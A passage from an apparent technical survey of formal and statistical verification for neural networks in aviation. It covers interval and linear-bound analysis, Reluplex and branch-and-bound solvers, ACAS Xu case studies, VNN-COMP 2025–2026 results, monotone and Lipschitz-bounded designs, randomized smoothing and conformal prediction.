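Urban and Miné report that by 2021 a faster variant of DeepPoly could handle networks of 967,000 units. The slides *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network* describe GPUPoly, which runs this type of analysis on graphics processors and returns either "Robust" or "Possibly non-robust", where the latter can be a false alarm.

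The number of units measures how large a network the analysis can process. How often the analysis succeeds depends heavily on the network's training and on the size of the permitted change. Many current verifiers remove some of the false alarms by using linear bounds as one stage of an exact search. The results above are for image classifiers and similar networks. They do not extend to today's large language models, which have many billions of weights and repeatedly multiply computed values, an operation that linear bounds approximate poorly.

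### What these approximations cannot prove

Better engineering cannot remove every false alarm. If a ReLU network with one hidden layer computes y = |x| for x between −1 and 1, interval analysis cannot prove that y ≤ 1, whatever the network's weights or number of units.

The proof uses the fact that interval analysis computes the upper bound by adding the largest contribution each hidden unit can make on its own. This sum equals the true maximum of 1 only if all units make their largest contributions at the same input. The absolute value reaches 1 at both ends of the range, so every unit would have to make its largest contribution at both ends. A single ReLU unit's contribution either never falls or never rises as x increases, so if it is the same at both ends, it is constant. The whole network would then be constant and could not compute the absolute value.

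Adding a layer that computes 1 − max(0, 1 − y) can avoid the problem. The new network has the same output for every x in the range, but we can now use intervals to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Whether a proof succeeds therefore depends partly on how the network computes the function.

The extra layer helps with only one question. For x from −0.5 to 0.5, the true maximum is 0.5, but intervals still give 1. Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved a general limit of this kind in 2021. For any network that classifies as few as three points, there is a true robustness property of those points that intervals cannot prove. Baader and colleagues had earlier proved that, for any continuous function on a bounded domain, some ReLU network approximates it with interval bounds as close to the true ones as we like. Such networks may be far too large to use, and ordinary training is not designed to find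 them.

Linear bounds have limits too. They belong to a wider group called convex relaxations, which replace the bent graph of a ReLU unit with a region that has no dents. The tightest such region for a single unit is a triangle, bounded below by 0 and z and above by the straight line that DeepPoly uses. But even the triangle is too loose for a network that picks the larger of two inputs a and b, each between 0 and 1:

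max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b)

The true maximum is 1. When a and b are both 1, the unit's input is 0 and its true output is 0, but the triangle allows any output up to 0.5, so the analysis gives an upper bound of 1.5. Splitting the inputs into a ≥ b and a < b gives the correct bound, because the output is then exactly a or b.

Baader and others proved in 2024 that redesigning the network does not completely solve this problem. No ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs gives exact limits for every box of inputs if the analysis approximates each unit separately. The theorem does not apply to methods that approximate several units together or split into cases, but those require more computation. Engineers also often don't need exact limits. For example, a calculated upper limit of 1.5 is enough to prove that the output stays below 2.

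### Covering a whole input domain

Most of the network results above concern inputs close to one chosen image. Proving robustness around a thousand images does not prove it for the images in between. But the soundness condition applies to any set of inputs, and it may be possible to analyze a network with only a few input variables over its whole domain.

*Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes how Collins Aerospace uses abstract interpretation to prove error limits for networks that approximate a function of a few bounded inputs. The engineers divide the domain into regions. For each region, a solver tries to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold at every point. Where the proof fails, they sample or generate more data and divide the region further. They applied the method to a network for an avionics function.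 If the proofs cover every region, the error limit also holds for inputs that were never in the data, whereas statistical limits hold only with a stated confidence.

Suppose we use the example network to approximate x² and want the error to stay below 0.3. The largest true error is 0.25, at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. In a region from a to b, with a at least 0, the network outputs at most b and x² is at least a², so the error is at most b − a². For the region from 0.25 to 0.5, this bound is 0.44, which is too high to prove the property. If we keep halving only the regions that fail, we need 30 regions to cover the whole range. They are narrow around 0.5 and −0.5, where the true error is closest to 0.3, and wider elsewhere. If we halved every region each time, we would need 64.

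The calculation relies on a formula for x². If engineers know the correct function only at sample points, they also need a justified limit on how fast it can change between them. The method also depends on having few inputs. Dividing each of five inputs into 30 parts would make 24.3 million regions, and a camera image has far too many inputs to divide this way.

Urban's Airbus tutorial, *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, compares different abstractions on networks that estimate an aircraft's braking distance. The networks are surrogates, meaning that they replace a slower or larger calculation. A safety property might be that the estimate never falls below some minimum for any permitted speed and weight. A hypersafety property involves comparing two or more runs of the network. For instance, an engineer might require that a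 heavier aircraft never gets a shorter estimate when all other conditions are the same.

To prove a property of this kind, the analyser has to follow two copies of the network and track how their inputs are related. In the example network, the output should never fall as x rises from 0 to 1. Computing a separate interval for each copy shows only that both outputs lie between 0 and 1, which does not rule out the larger input giving the smaller output. Linear bounds are exact on this range and show that each output equals its input, so the difference between the outputs equals the difference between the inputs, which cannot be negative when x rises.

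## Constraint solving and exact search

When an abstract interpreter cannot prove a property, engineers do not know whether the property is false or the approximation is too loose. They can find out with a constraint solver. They write the network's arithmetic and the negation of the property as a list of conditions, and the solver searches for values that satisfy all of them. Any solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds. Most of the strongest verifiers for neural networks now search in this way. The method does not clearly belong to any of aviation's three categories.

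### The network as a list of constraints

For the example network and the property y ≤ 1, the conditions are:

- −1 ≤ x ≤ 1
- p = max(0, x)
- q = max(0, −x)
- y = p + q
- y > 1

The last condition is the negated property. All the conditions are linear except the two that contain a max, and computers solve linear conditions quickly. Each max also becomes linear once we know whether its unit is on, so that it passes its input along, or off, so that it outputs 0. Two units have four on/off patterns:

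| First unit | Second unit | Possible x | y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0 only | x + (−x) | 0 |
| on | off | 0 to 1 | x | 1 |
| off | on | −1 to 0 | −x | 1 |
| off | off | 0 only | 0 | 0 |

No pattern allows y > 1, so the conditions are unsatisfiable and the property is proved. If we change the last condition to y > 0.9, the second row has solutions such as x = 0.95, which refutes the property y ≤ 0.9.

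This method is complete in exact arithmetic because there are finitely many patterns. However, the number of patterns doubles with each extra unit, so a practical solver cannot go through them all.

### Satisfiability modulo theories

A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) has two parts. One makes yes-or-no choices, such as which units are on, and the other checks whether those choices are consistent with a theory, here the arithmetic of real numbers.

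General-purpose solvers performed poorly on neural networks. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested four SMT solvers and a commercial optimiser on eight simple queries about two collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of four hours. Two of the SMT solvers solved none of the queries, the other two solved two each, and the optimiser solved three. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues designed for ReLU networks, solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

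Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear conditions that starts from trial values and repairs whichever ones break a condition. In Reluplex the trial values may also break a max condition for a while. The worked example in the paper happens to be the network used here. (Katz and colleagues describe its output as always identical to its input, which is true only when x is not negative.) They ask whether any x from 0 to 1 gives a y from 0.5 to 1:

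| Repair | x | Input, output of first unit | Input, output of second unit | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | y is not the sum of the outputs |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | the first output should be 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | the first input should equal x |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.5 | the second input should equal −x |
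| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

Reluplex found the solution x = 0.5 without fixing any unit as on or off. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a unit only after repairing that unit five times.

A split often settles other units too. In the example, splitting on the first unit also settles the second unit's output, which leaves the two cases of the earlier deductive proof instead of the four in the table. On the collision-avoidance networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units settled the rest. Reluplex also traces each contradiction to its cause. If it is eight splits deep and the fifth caused the contradiction, it can undo the last three at once.

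Researchers are still building on this design. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, presents a framework for convolutional networks.

### Mixed-integer programming and branch and bound

Mixed-integer programming finds the largest or smallest value of a linear quantity when some of the variables must be whole numbers. To describe a ReLU unit, an engineer adds a variable d that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. For an input z between −1 and 1, the output h is max(0, z) exactly when

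h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ d and h ≤ z + 1 − d

These conditions force h to equal z when d = 1 and 0 when d = 0. The optimiser then maximises y. It usually starts by letting d take any value from 0 to 1, which gives the same triangle around the unit's graph as the linear relaxations used in abstract interpretation. For the example network, this relaxation is again enough to prove y ≤ 1.

When the relaxed answer is too loose, the optimiser divides the problem and tries again on each part. This is branch and bound, and it works with any sound way of calculating bounds. Take a network that computes the largest of three inputs a, b and c, each between 0 and 1:

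m = b + max(0, a − b)

y = c + max(0, m − c)

The true maximum of y is 1. Suppose the property is y ≤ 1.6, and the verifier uses linear bounds like those of DeepPoly:

| Part of the problem | Upper limit on y | Is y ≤ 1.6 proved? |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 1.9 | undecided |
| First unit on (a ≥ b) | 1.5 | yes |
| First unit off (a ≤ b) | 1.5 | yes |

The verifier does not need to split on the second unit. For the property y ≤ 1.2, it would have to split both parts again, which produces all four patterns. A property that holds by a wide margin therefore tends to take much less computation to prove than one that barely holds.

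Verifiers that compute linear bounds on graphics processors and combine them with branch and bound led the field's annual competition in 2025 and 2026, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN won both years. It tightens its linear bounds by adjusting their slopes, includes the conditions from each split in the calculation, and switches to mixed-integer programming for some smaller networks.

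### ACAS Xu

The best-known test case for these methods is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It gives one of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right (1.5 degrees a second), or a strong turn left or right (3 degrees a second). The original design looks up the advice in a table that takes more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for certified avionics. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table in less than 3 megabytes.

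The table has seven inputs. Two of them, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, determine which of 45 networks to use. The chosen network takes the other five: the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two speeds. It has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers and gives each piece of advice a score, where the lowest is best. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that these tests cannot rule out faults between the tested points.

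They used Reluplex to check ten properties, some on most of the networks and others on only one:

| Property | Networks where it was proved | Violated | Ran out of time | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. With a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
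| 3 and 4. With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 84 (42 each) | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent within a certain region (one network each) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 89 |
| 7. With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8. With a large vertical separation and previous advice of "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |

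The hours cover only the questions that Reluplex settled, and come to about ten days of computing.

The two sets of counterexamples had different causes. For property 8, Reluplex found an input where the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to remove it. The 35 violations of property 2 turned out to be acceptable behavior that the property had, in effect, wrongly ruled out. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so an aircraft that is already turning may be told to continue even when the intruder is far away.

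Katz and colleagues also tested one network for local robustness around five arbitrary inputs. At one, the network's advice could change within a distance of 0.05 but not within 0.025. At another, the network was robust even within 0.1, but proving this took four hours, while proving robustness within 0.01 took six seconds.

Later verifiers are far faster than Reluplex. The 2026 competition checked properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, 186 questions in all. Three tools solved every question within the 116-second limit for each, including the five that Reluplex had failed to solve. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. PyRAT, a French verifier, took less than three seconds for each of the first 45 questions, which are evidently property 1 on each network. Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours on that property.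 Faster hardware accounts for some of the difference.

None of the ten properties concerns whether the aircraft stay apart, which depends on a long series of decisions that each change the inputs to the next. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their results with an existing analysis of a table-based version, which had looked for regions where no collision can occur. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the whole loop with the 45 networks. Even assuming perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies straight, they found encounters that end in a collision. The networks are an early research prototype, but the result shows that a set of proved properties may reveal little about whether a system achieves its purpose.

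Certification specialists have also used ACAS Xu as a case study. In 2021 several members of the DEEL workgroup proposed a hybrid design that pairs the networks with a safety net made from part of the original tables. EASA made ACAS Xu one of three aviation cases in MLEAP, a research project on approving machine learning that published its final report in May 2024. The other two were speech recognition for air traffic control and visual inspection for maintenance. ACAS Xu is by far the easiest of the three to verify, because each network has only five inputs and its outputs can be checked against the correct answers in the original tables, while no such tables exist for speech or photographs.

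### How hard the problem is

Katz and colleagues also proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a given ReLU network satisfies given linear conditions on the input and the resulting output. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, and an NP-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class.

The proof shows that a network can imitate 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. The question in 3-SAT is whether we can make each of several variables true or false so that a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c", are all true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then "not c" is 1 − c, and "a or b or c" is

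1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)

which is 1 if any of the three is 1 and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the verifier has to decide whether the total can reach n.

Each input must also be exactly 0 or 1. The condition Katz and colleagues published for this does not work, because it also allows x = 0.5, but it is easy to repair. For x from 0 to 1, x − max(0, 2x − 1) is zero only at 0 and 1, so the engineer can require it to be zero for every input. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could then solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and therefore every problem in NP.

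Such a fast method exists if and only if P equals NP, which is an open question. Most computer scientists expect that P does not equal NP, in which case every complete verifier will be impractically slow on some networks. The theorem also suggests why proofs can be so much larger than counterexamples. Running the network on one input is enough to confirm a violation, but a proof has to rule out a violation on every input. If another widely held conjecture is correct, some true properties have no short proof in any system.

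These worst-case results are of little use for predicting how hard a particular network is to verify. Reluplex, for example, settled most of the ACAS Xu questions with far fewer nested splits than each network's 300 units would allow.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis made a stronger claim, that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a proof that the proof assistant Lean has checked, as Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published its own refutation the same month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, whose title refers to a running time that grows more slowly than any exponential. Any lower bound on verification time that assumes the hypothesis is therefore no longer supported. NP-completeness does not depend on the hypothesis, so it still stands. The refutation also does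 not make verification practical, because a method can take less than exponential time and still be too slow to use. For example, 2^(n/log₂ n) grows more slowly than any exponential, but at n = 1,000 it is about 10^30 steps.

### The verification competition

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It won the 2025 competition with 2,575 problems solved across 16 benchmarks.

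The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, answered 92% of the questions. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple program, searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without splitting. It answered 46%, so nearly half the questions did not need an exact search.

The overall share depends heavily on which questions the organisers include. These are some of the winner's results:

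| Benchmark | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Violated | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

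Sentence classification accounts for almost a third of all the questions, and without it the winner's share falls to 91%. Its networks are also tiny, because a language model first converts each sentence into numbers and the verifier examines only a small classifier that takes 30 of those numbers as input. Some of the VGG-16 questions allow a change to only a single pixel, so that result is less impressive than the network's large size suggests. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters as VGG-16, and their designers had simplified them to make verification easier, yet more than a third of the questions about them went unanswered.

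Another benchmark uses image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN had run for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 questions about them, and it failed to settle 5% overall and 14% for one of the six networks. The organisers chose 60 questions, favouring hard ones, and the winner settled 38.

A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one costs 150 and no answer scores zero. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample:

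| Tool | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

Agate's developer attributes its poor showing partly to a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. The organisers catch such errors easily by running the network on the proposed input. False proofs are much harder to detect, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

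On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, 77 more than any other tool, and received full marks. The proofs may be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed the properties for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave wrong answers on two other benchmarks, including three on ACAS Xu, so its 200 reported proofs need independent confirmation.

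The number of errors can depend on how strictly the organisers judge counterexamples. In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues found that, because of rounding, the same input could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. When they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, they accepted more counterexamples, which contradicted more of the claimed proofs. SobolBox's count of wrong answers rose from 55 to 437, and NNV's rose from 0 to 19. In 2026 a counterexample had to violate the property without any tolerance before it could count against another tool's proof.

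Two benchmarks test soundness more directly. One consists of 3-SAT problems turned into networks, so the organisers know every answer in advance. Four tools solved all 100. In the other, the designers hid counterexamples where the usual searches tend to miss them. The winner gave its only wrong answer on this benchmark, and NeuralSAT gave eight.

### What kind of result is "unsatisfiable"?

An "unsatisfiable" answer is arguably a deductive proof. Katz and colleagues present Reluplex as a set of derivation rules. A successful proof is a tree in which every branch ends in a contradiction, and they show that such a tree exists exactly when the conditions have no solution. For these questions, at least in exact arithmetic, a claim is true of the network if and only if it can be derived from the network's description.

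It could equally be called a model check, because the solver checks whether a given property is true of one fixed network, and bounded model checkers pass similar formulas to the same kinds of solver. The bounds the solver uses often come from abstract interpretation. PyRAT's developers describe it as an abstract-interpretation tool, but it also uses branch and bound and, given enough time, always reaches an answer on ReLU networks. Newcomb and Ochoa avoid choosing between these labels by giving SMT and mixed-integer programming each its own category, separate from model checking.

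The table of four patterns at the start of this section is both a proof by cases and an exhaustive search of a finite list, and each row describes a whole set of inputs at once. It is useful as evidence because the rows cover every possible x and the largest y in each row is correct.

An "unsatisfiable" answer does not always mean that a tool has proved the property. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for extreme values and reports "unsatisfiable" if the range it finds contains no violation. Its developer says these answers are unsound because the search may miss the true extremes. On ACAS Xu in 2026, it still gave 115 "unsatisfiable" answers without a recorded error. α,β-CROWN gave the same answer for 139 properties, but its method is meant to rule out violations for every possible input.

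A certification reviewer therefore has to check that the solver could not have missed a solution. For branch and bound, the applicant must show that the parts cover the whole input range, that the bounds are sound and that every part ended in a proof. This argument is the same whichever of aviation's three categories the applicant chooses.

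## Guarantees by design and guarantees that hold with a stated probability

Engineers can sometimes avoid searching a trained network for violations by choosing a design that guarantees a property whatever weights training produces, or by accepting a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. Neither approach fits aviation's three categories, but both seem to meet the DEEL definition, which accepts guarantees from any field of mathematics. Properties guaranteed by design have ordinary proofs. Statistical guarantees are harder to classify because a conclusion about a particular system can be false even when every calculation and assumption behind it is correct.

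### Monotone networks

Here, a function is monotone if raising an input never lowers the output. The braking-distance estimates described earlier, for instance, should be monotone in the aircraft's weight. A network is guaranteed to be monotone if it has no negative weights and its activation functions never decrease. Each layer then preserves order, so the whole network does too. The training program can keep the weights nonnegative by resetting any negative weight to zero after each update.

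The condition is stricter than necessary. The network max(0, x) − max(0, −x) has two negative weights, yet it computes x, which rises everywhere. More seriously, a ReLU network without negative weights can compute only convex functions, whose graphs never bend downwards, so it cannot represent a quantity that rises and then levels off. Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, avoided this by using an S-shaped activation function. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) reports that such functions can stall training if the initial weights are poor, and proposes alternating between units that level off on opposite sides. For example, 1 + min(0, max(0, x) − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and then stays there, without negative weights.

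### Networks that never underestimate

Gauffriau and colleagues, working in the DEEL project, wanted to replace a slow aircraft simulation with a small network. An onboard computer compares the result with a threshold before launching an action, and an underestimate could cause it to launch the action when doing so is unsafe. The simulation has six inputs, and its output never decreases when any of them increases.

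Their method divides the input domain into boxes. Let a be the corner of a box where all inputs are lowest, and b the corner where all are highest. The true function f is monotone, so it never exceeds f(b) inside the box. If the network g is also monotone, it never falls below g(a) there. One comparison, g(a) ≥ f(b), therefore covers every point x in the box:

g(x) ≥ g(a) ≥ f(b) ≥ f(x)

After training, the engineers make this comparison for every box. If any comparison fails, they can enlarge the network and train it again.

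Suppose f is x² for x from 0 to 1, and the network is g(x) = max(0, x) + c. With four equal intervals, the comparisons succeed only if c is at least 0.25. With 100 intervals, 0.01 is enough. Even with c = 0, g is never below f, because x is never less than x² in this range, but no finite number of equal intervals can show it this way. The network therefore loses some accuracy in exchange for the guarantee, and smaller intervals reduce the loss.

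The cost was high for the aircraft simulation:

| Network | Tests in which it did not underestimate | Root-mean-square error | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.1% | 3.3 | no |
| Ordinary, trained on targets raised by 300 | 100% | 302.6 | no |
| Monotone, with the box comparisons | 100% | 309.3 | yes |

Gauffriau and colleagues considered the accuracy acceptable for this application, where an overestimate only makes the aircraft launch the action less often. The last two networks are about equally accurate and both passed every test, but only one has a proof. The 150,000 grid points allow about seven values for each of the six inputs, which probably explains much of the error and is why the method needs few inputs. The true function must also be monotone, or the proof doesn't apply.

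Monotonicity can also help with systems that run in a loop. In the taxiing example, the next offset is s − sign(s) + w, which never falls as the offset s or the wind w rises. To show that an aircraft starting at 0 never drifts past 1 on the right, we need to check only the highest permitted values, s = 1 and w = 1. They give a next offset of 1, so lower values can't give a larger one.

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, apply this idea to systems they can observe only through a simulator. They train a monotone network as a barrier certificate, a function that is low in the starting states, high in the unsafe states and unable to cross a fixed level in between. Because the system and the network are both monotone, a finite number of checks at the edges of boxes proves this for all states. They certified a network of oscillators with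 13,659 variables and a traffic network with 1,000. The method works only if engineers know from the physics that the system is monotone, and if any state above an unsafe state is also unsafe.

### Networks with bounded sensitivity

A function has a Lipschitz bound L if moving its input by a distance r never changes its output by more than L × r. The smallest such number is its Lipschitz constant. For a classifier, the useful output is the margin, the winning label's score minus a competitor's. If the margin at some input is m, then at any input within distance r it is still at least m − L × r. This is positive as long as

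r < m / L

The certified radius is m / L. With several competing labels, the certifier calculates a radius for each and takes the smallest. In the earlier traffic-sign example, the margin is 3 and L is 10, so the radius is 0.3.

The usual way to find a bound is to multiply the layers' stretching factors, or norms, as the verified certifier described earlier does. In the example network, the first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), so moving x by 1 moves the pair by √2. The max step doesn't increase distances. The last layer adds the two numbers, which can stretch a distance by another √2 when both change by the same amount, so the bound is √2 × √2 = 2.

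The true constant is 1, because y is the absolute value of x. The product is too high because the last layer's worst case requires the two hidden outputs to rise together, which they never do. Since y = 0 at x = 0, a bound of 2 proves only that y ≤ 2 for x from −1 to 1, while the true constant would prove that y ≤ 1.

A loose bound can still be useful. If an alarm sounds when y exceeds 0.9, the margin at x = 0.5 is 0.4, so a bound of 2 certifies a radius of 0.2, while the true constant would certify 0.4. A Lipschitz bound also lets an engineer limit what the network can output between tested inputs. If we test the network at −1, −0.8, −0.6 and so on up to 1, these 11 results and the bound of 2 prove that y ≤ 1.1 everywhere in the range. With this bound, no finite number of evenly spaced tests proves y ≤ 1, because the bound always allows a slightly higher value between the last two points.

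Designers can limit sensitivity by keeping every layer's norm at or below 1, which keeps the whole network's sensitivity at or below 1. Delseny and colleagues also mention penalizing high sensitivity during training, but a penalty only encourages low sensitivity, so engineers must still calculate a bound afterwards. Murray notes that recent work applies such certification to models with billions of parameters. The certificates assume exact arithmetic unless the certifier also allows for rounding.

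### Tests without a failure

Suppose a network passes n independent tests, each drawn from the conditions in which it will operate. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of passing all n is (1 − p)^n. We can rule out, at 95% confidence, any p that would make this chance less than 5%. The limit is where

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), so pn is about ln 20, or 3.0, and the limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. If one of the n tests fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

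Showing that a system fails at most once in 1,000 tries thus takes about 3,000 successful tests, and showing one in a billion takes 3 billion. Engineers must also convert failures per test into the units of the safety requirement. Delseny and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that misses one obstacle in 1,000. In a city with one obstacle a minute, it fails 0.06 times an hour, or about once every 17 hours. In the countryside, with one obstacle an hour, it fails once every 1,000 hours.

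The result also depends on how the engineers chose the tests. A million random inputs to the example network would almost certainly miss the two end points where the property y < 1 fails, and the limit of three failures in a million would be correct for inputs drawn that way. But if a real sensor often sticks at its maximum reading of 1, the property fails each time the sensor sticks.

### Certificates from random noise

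Randomised smoothing uses statistics to certify local robustness. Instead of classifying an image once, the system classifies many copies with random noise added and returns the most common label. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved how far an attacker can move the image without changing this label. If a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability p, and p is above one half, the certified radius is

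σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

The proof uses the worst case for a given p, which is the classifier that an attacker could fool most easily. Its boundary is flat and at right angles to the direction in which the attacker moves the image. For a noisy copy to stay on the right side with probability p, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image. Moving the image that far puts it on the boundary, where half the noisy copies get the other label. Every other classifier with the same p can tolerate at least as large a move.

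The alarm in the example network shows this in one dimension. At x = 0.5 with σ = 0.2, a noisy copy sets off the alarm if the noise exceeds 0.4, or two standard deviations. So p is about 0.977, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2 and the radius is 0.4, which is exactly the distance from x to the alarm threshold.

Smoothing is closely related to Lipschitz certification. As Cohen and colleagues note, later work showed that the function Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz bound of 1/σ for any original classifier. The function equals zero where the label changes, so dividing its value by 1/σ gives the radius again. Because the averaging creates the bound, there is no need to calculate one from the weights, and the method works for networks of any size or design. In 2019 it was the only certified defence shown to be feasible on full-size ImageNet photographs. On these, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of images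 at a radius of 0.5 and for 12% at a radius of 3. A radius of 1 covers turning one black pixel white, or changing 1,000 pixels by about 3% of full brightness each.

The probability of error enters because nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network. As *Double Down on Defense* (2026) describes the standard procedure, one set of noisy copies selects the label and a separate set yields a lower limit on p, which is correct with probability at least 1 − α. The certifier then uses this limit in place of p. For σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, this gives:

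| Noisy copies | Copies with the winning label | Lower limit on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 990 | 0.976 | 0.99 |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 0.989 | 1.15 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

When all copies agree, the calculation is the same as for tests without a failure. *RRISE* (2026) calls the result a "high probability radius", which is more accurate than "certified radius". Among 10,000 images, up to ten on average could have a lower limit that is too high, though not every such error makes the certificate false. The certificate applies to the ideal majority label, which the system can only estimate by sampling when it runs.

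Smoothing also usually requires training the network on noisy images, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) finds that certified accuracy otherwise falls sharply. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the method to models that process both images and text. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that the noise level can vary between images as long as it is constant within each certified region. If another statistical method checks that the noise level is constant, the final confidence level has to allow for errors in both the check and the certification. *Position* (2025) argues that even certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure.

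### Generalisation bounds and conformal prediction

A generalisation bound guarantees, with a stated probability, that a network's error on new data is no more than its error on the training data plus an allowance. Many such bounds are very weak because they cover every possible setting of the weights at once, not just the one training selects. One standard allowance is roughly √(V/N), where N is the number of training examples and V measures how many different patterns the model can fit. In an example from Delseny and colleagues, a network with V = 100,000 would need about 10^15 training examples to reduce the allowance to 0.00001. They call this "practically intractable", but add that tighter bounds exist in some cases.

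If the engineers instead test one frozen network on fresh data, 300,000 tests without a failure support the same error rate at 95% confidence. They need far fewer examples because the claim covers only one setting of the weights. For certification, a generalisation bound is therefore usually a poor substitute for a separate test set.

Conformal prediction attaches a range to each prediction instead of limiting the overall error. Suppose a network estimates distances, and engineers measure its errors on 99 fresh examples. They sort the errors by size and extend the range around each new estimate by the 90th smallest error in both directions. If a new example comes from the same source as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, so the range has at least a 90% chance of containing the true distance.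 The method works with any model and needs no retraining.

The 90% is an average over all inputs. If a fifth of the examples come from the night, the range could contain the truth 99% of the time by day and only 54% at night. A pilot landing at night needs to know the night figure. "Marginal" is the usual term for guarantees that hold on average. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes smoothing certificates that need less computation and have marginal guarantees.

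### Vision-based landing

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) presents a certification argument for a neural network that finds the runway in camera images. Durand and Dubois worked at Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft. The argument is built around an estimate of how often the network fails. They treated the network as a black box because architectures change quickly and the formal verifiers of the time could not handle large networks. Satellite navigation and other systems check the network's output, so in their hazard analysis they allowed it to miss the runway in one approach out of 10,000. They note that EASA considers an estimated failure probability necessary but not sufficient. Their framework also requires a development process suited to the assurance level and records that trace the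 model and its data.

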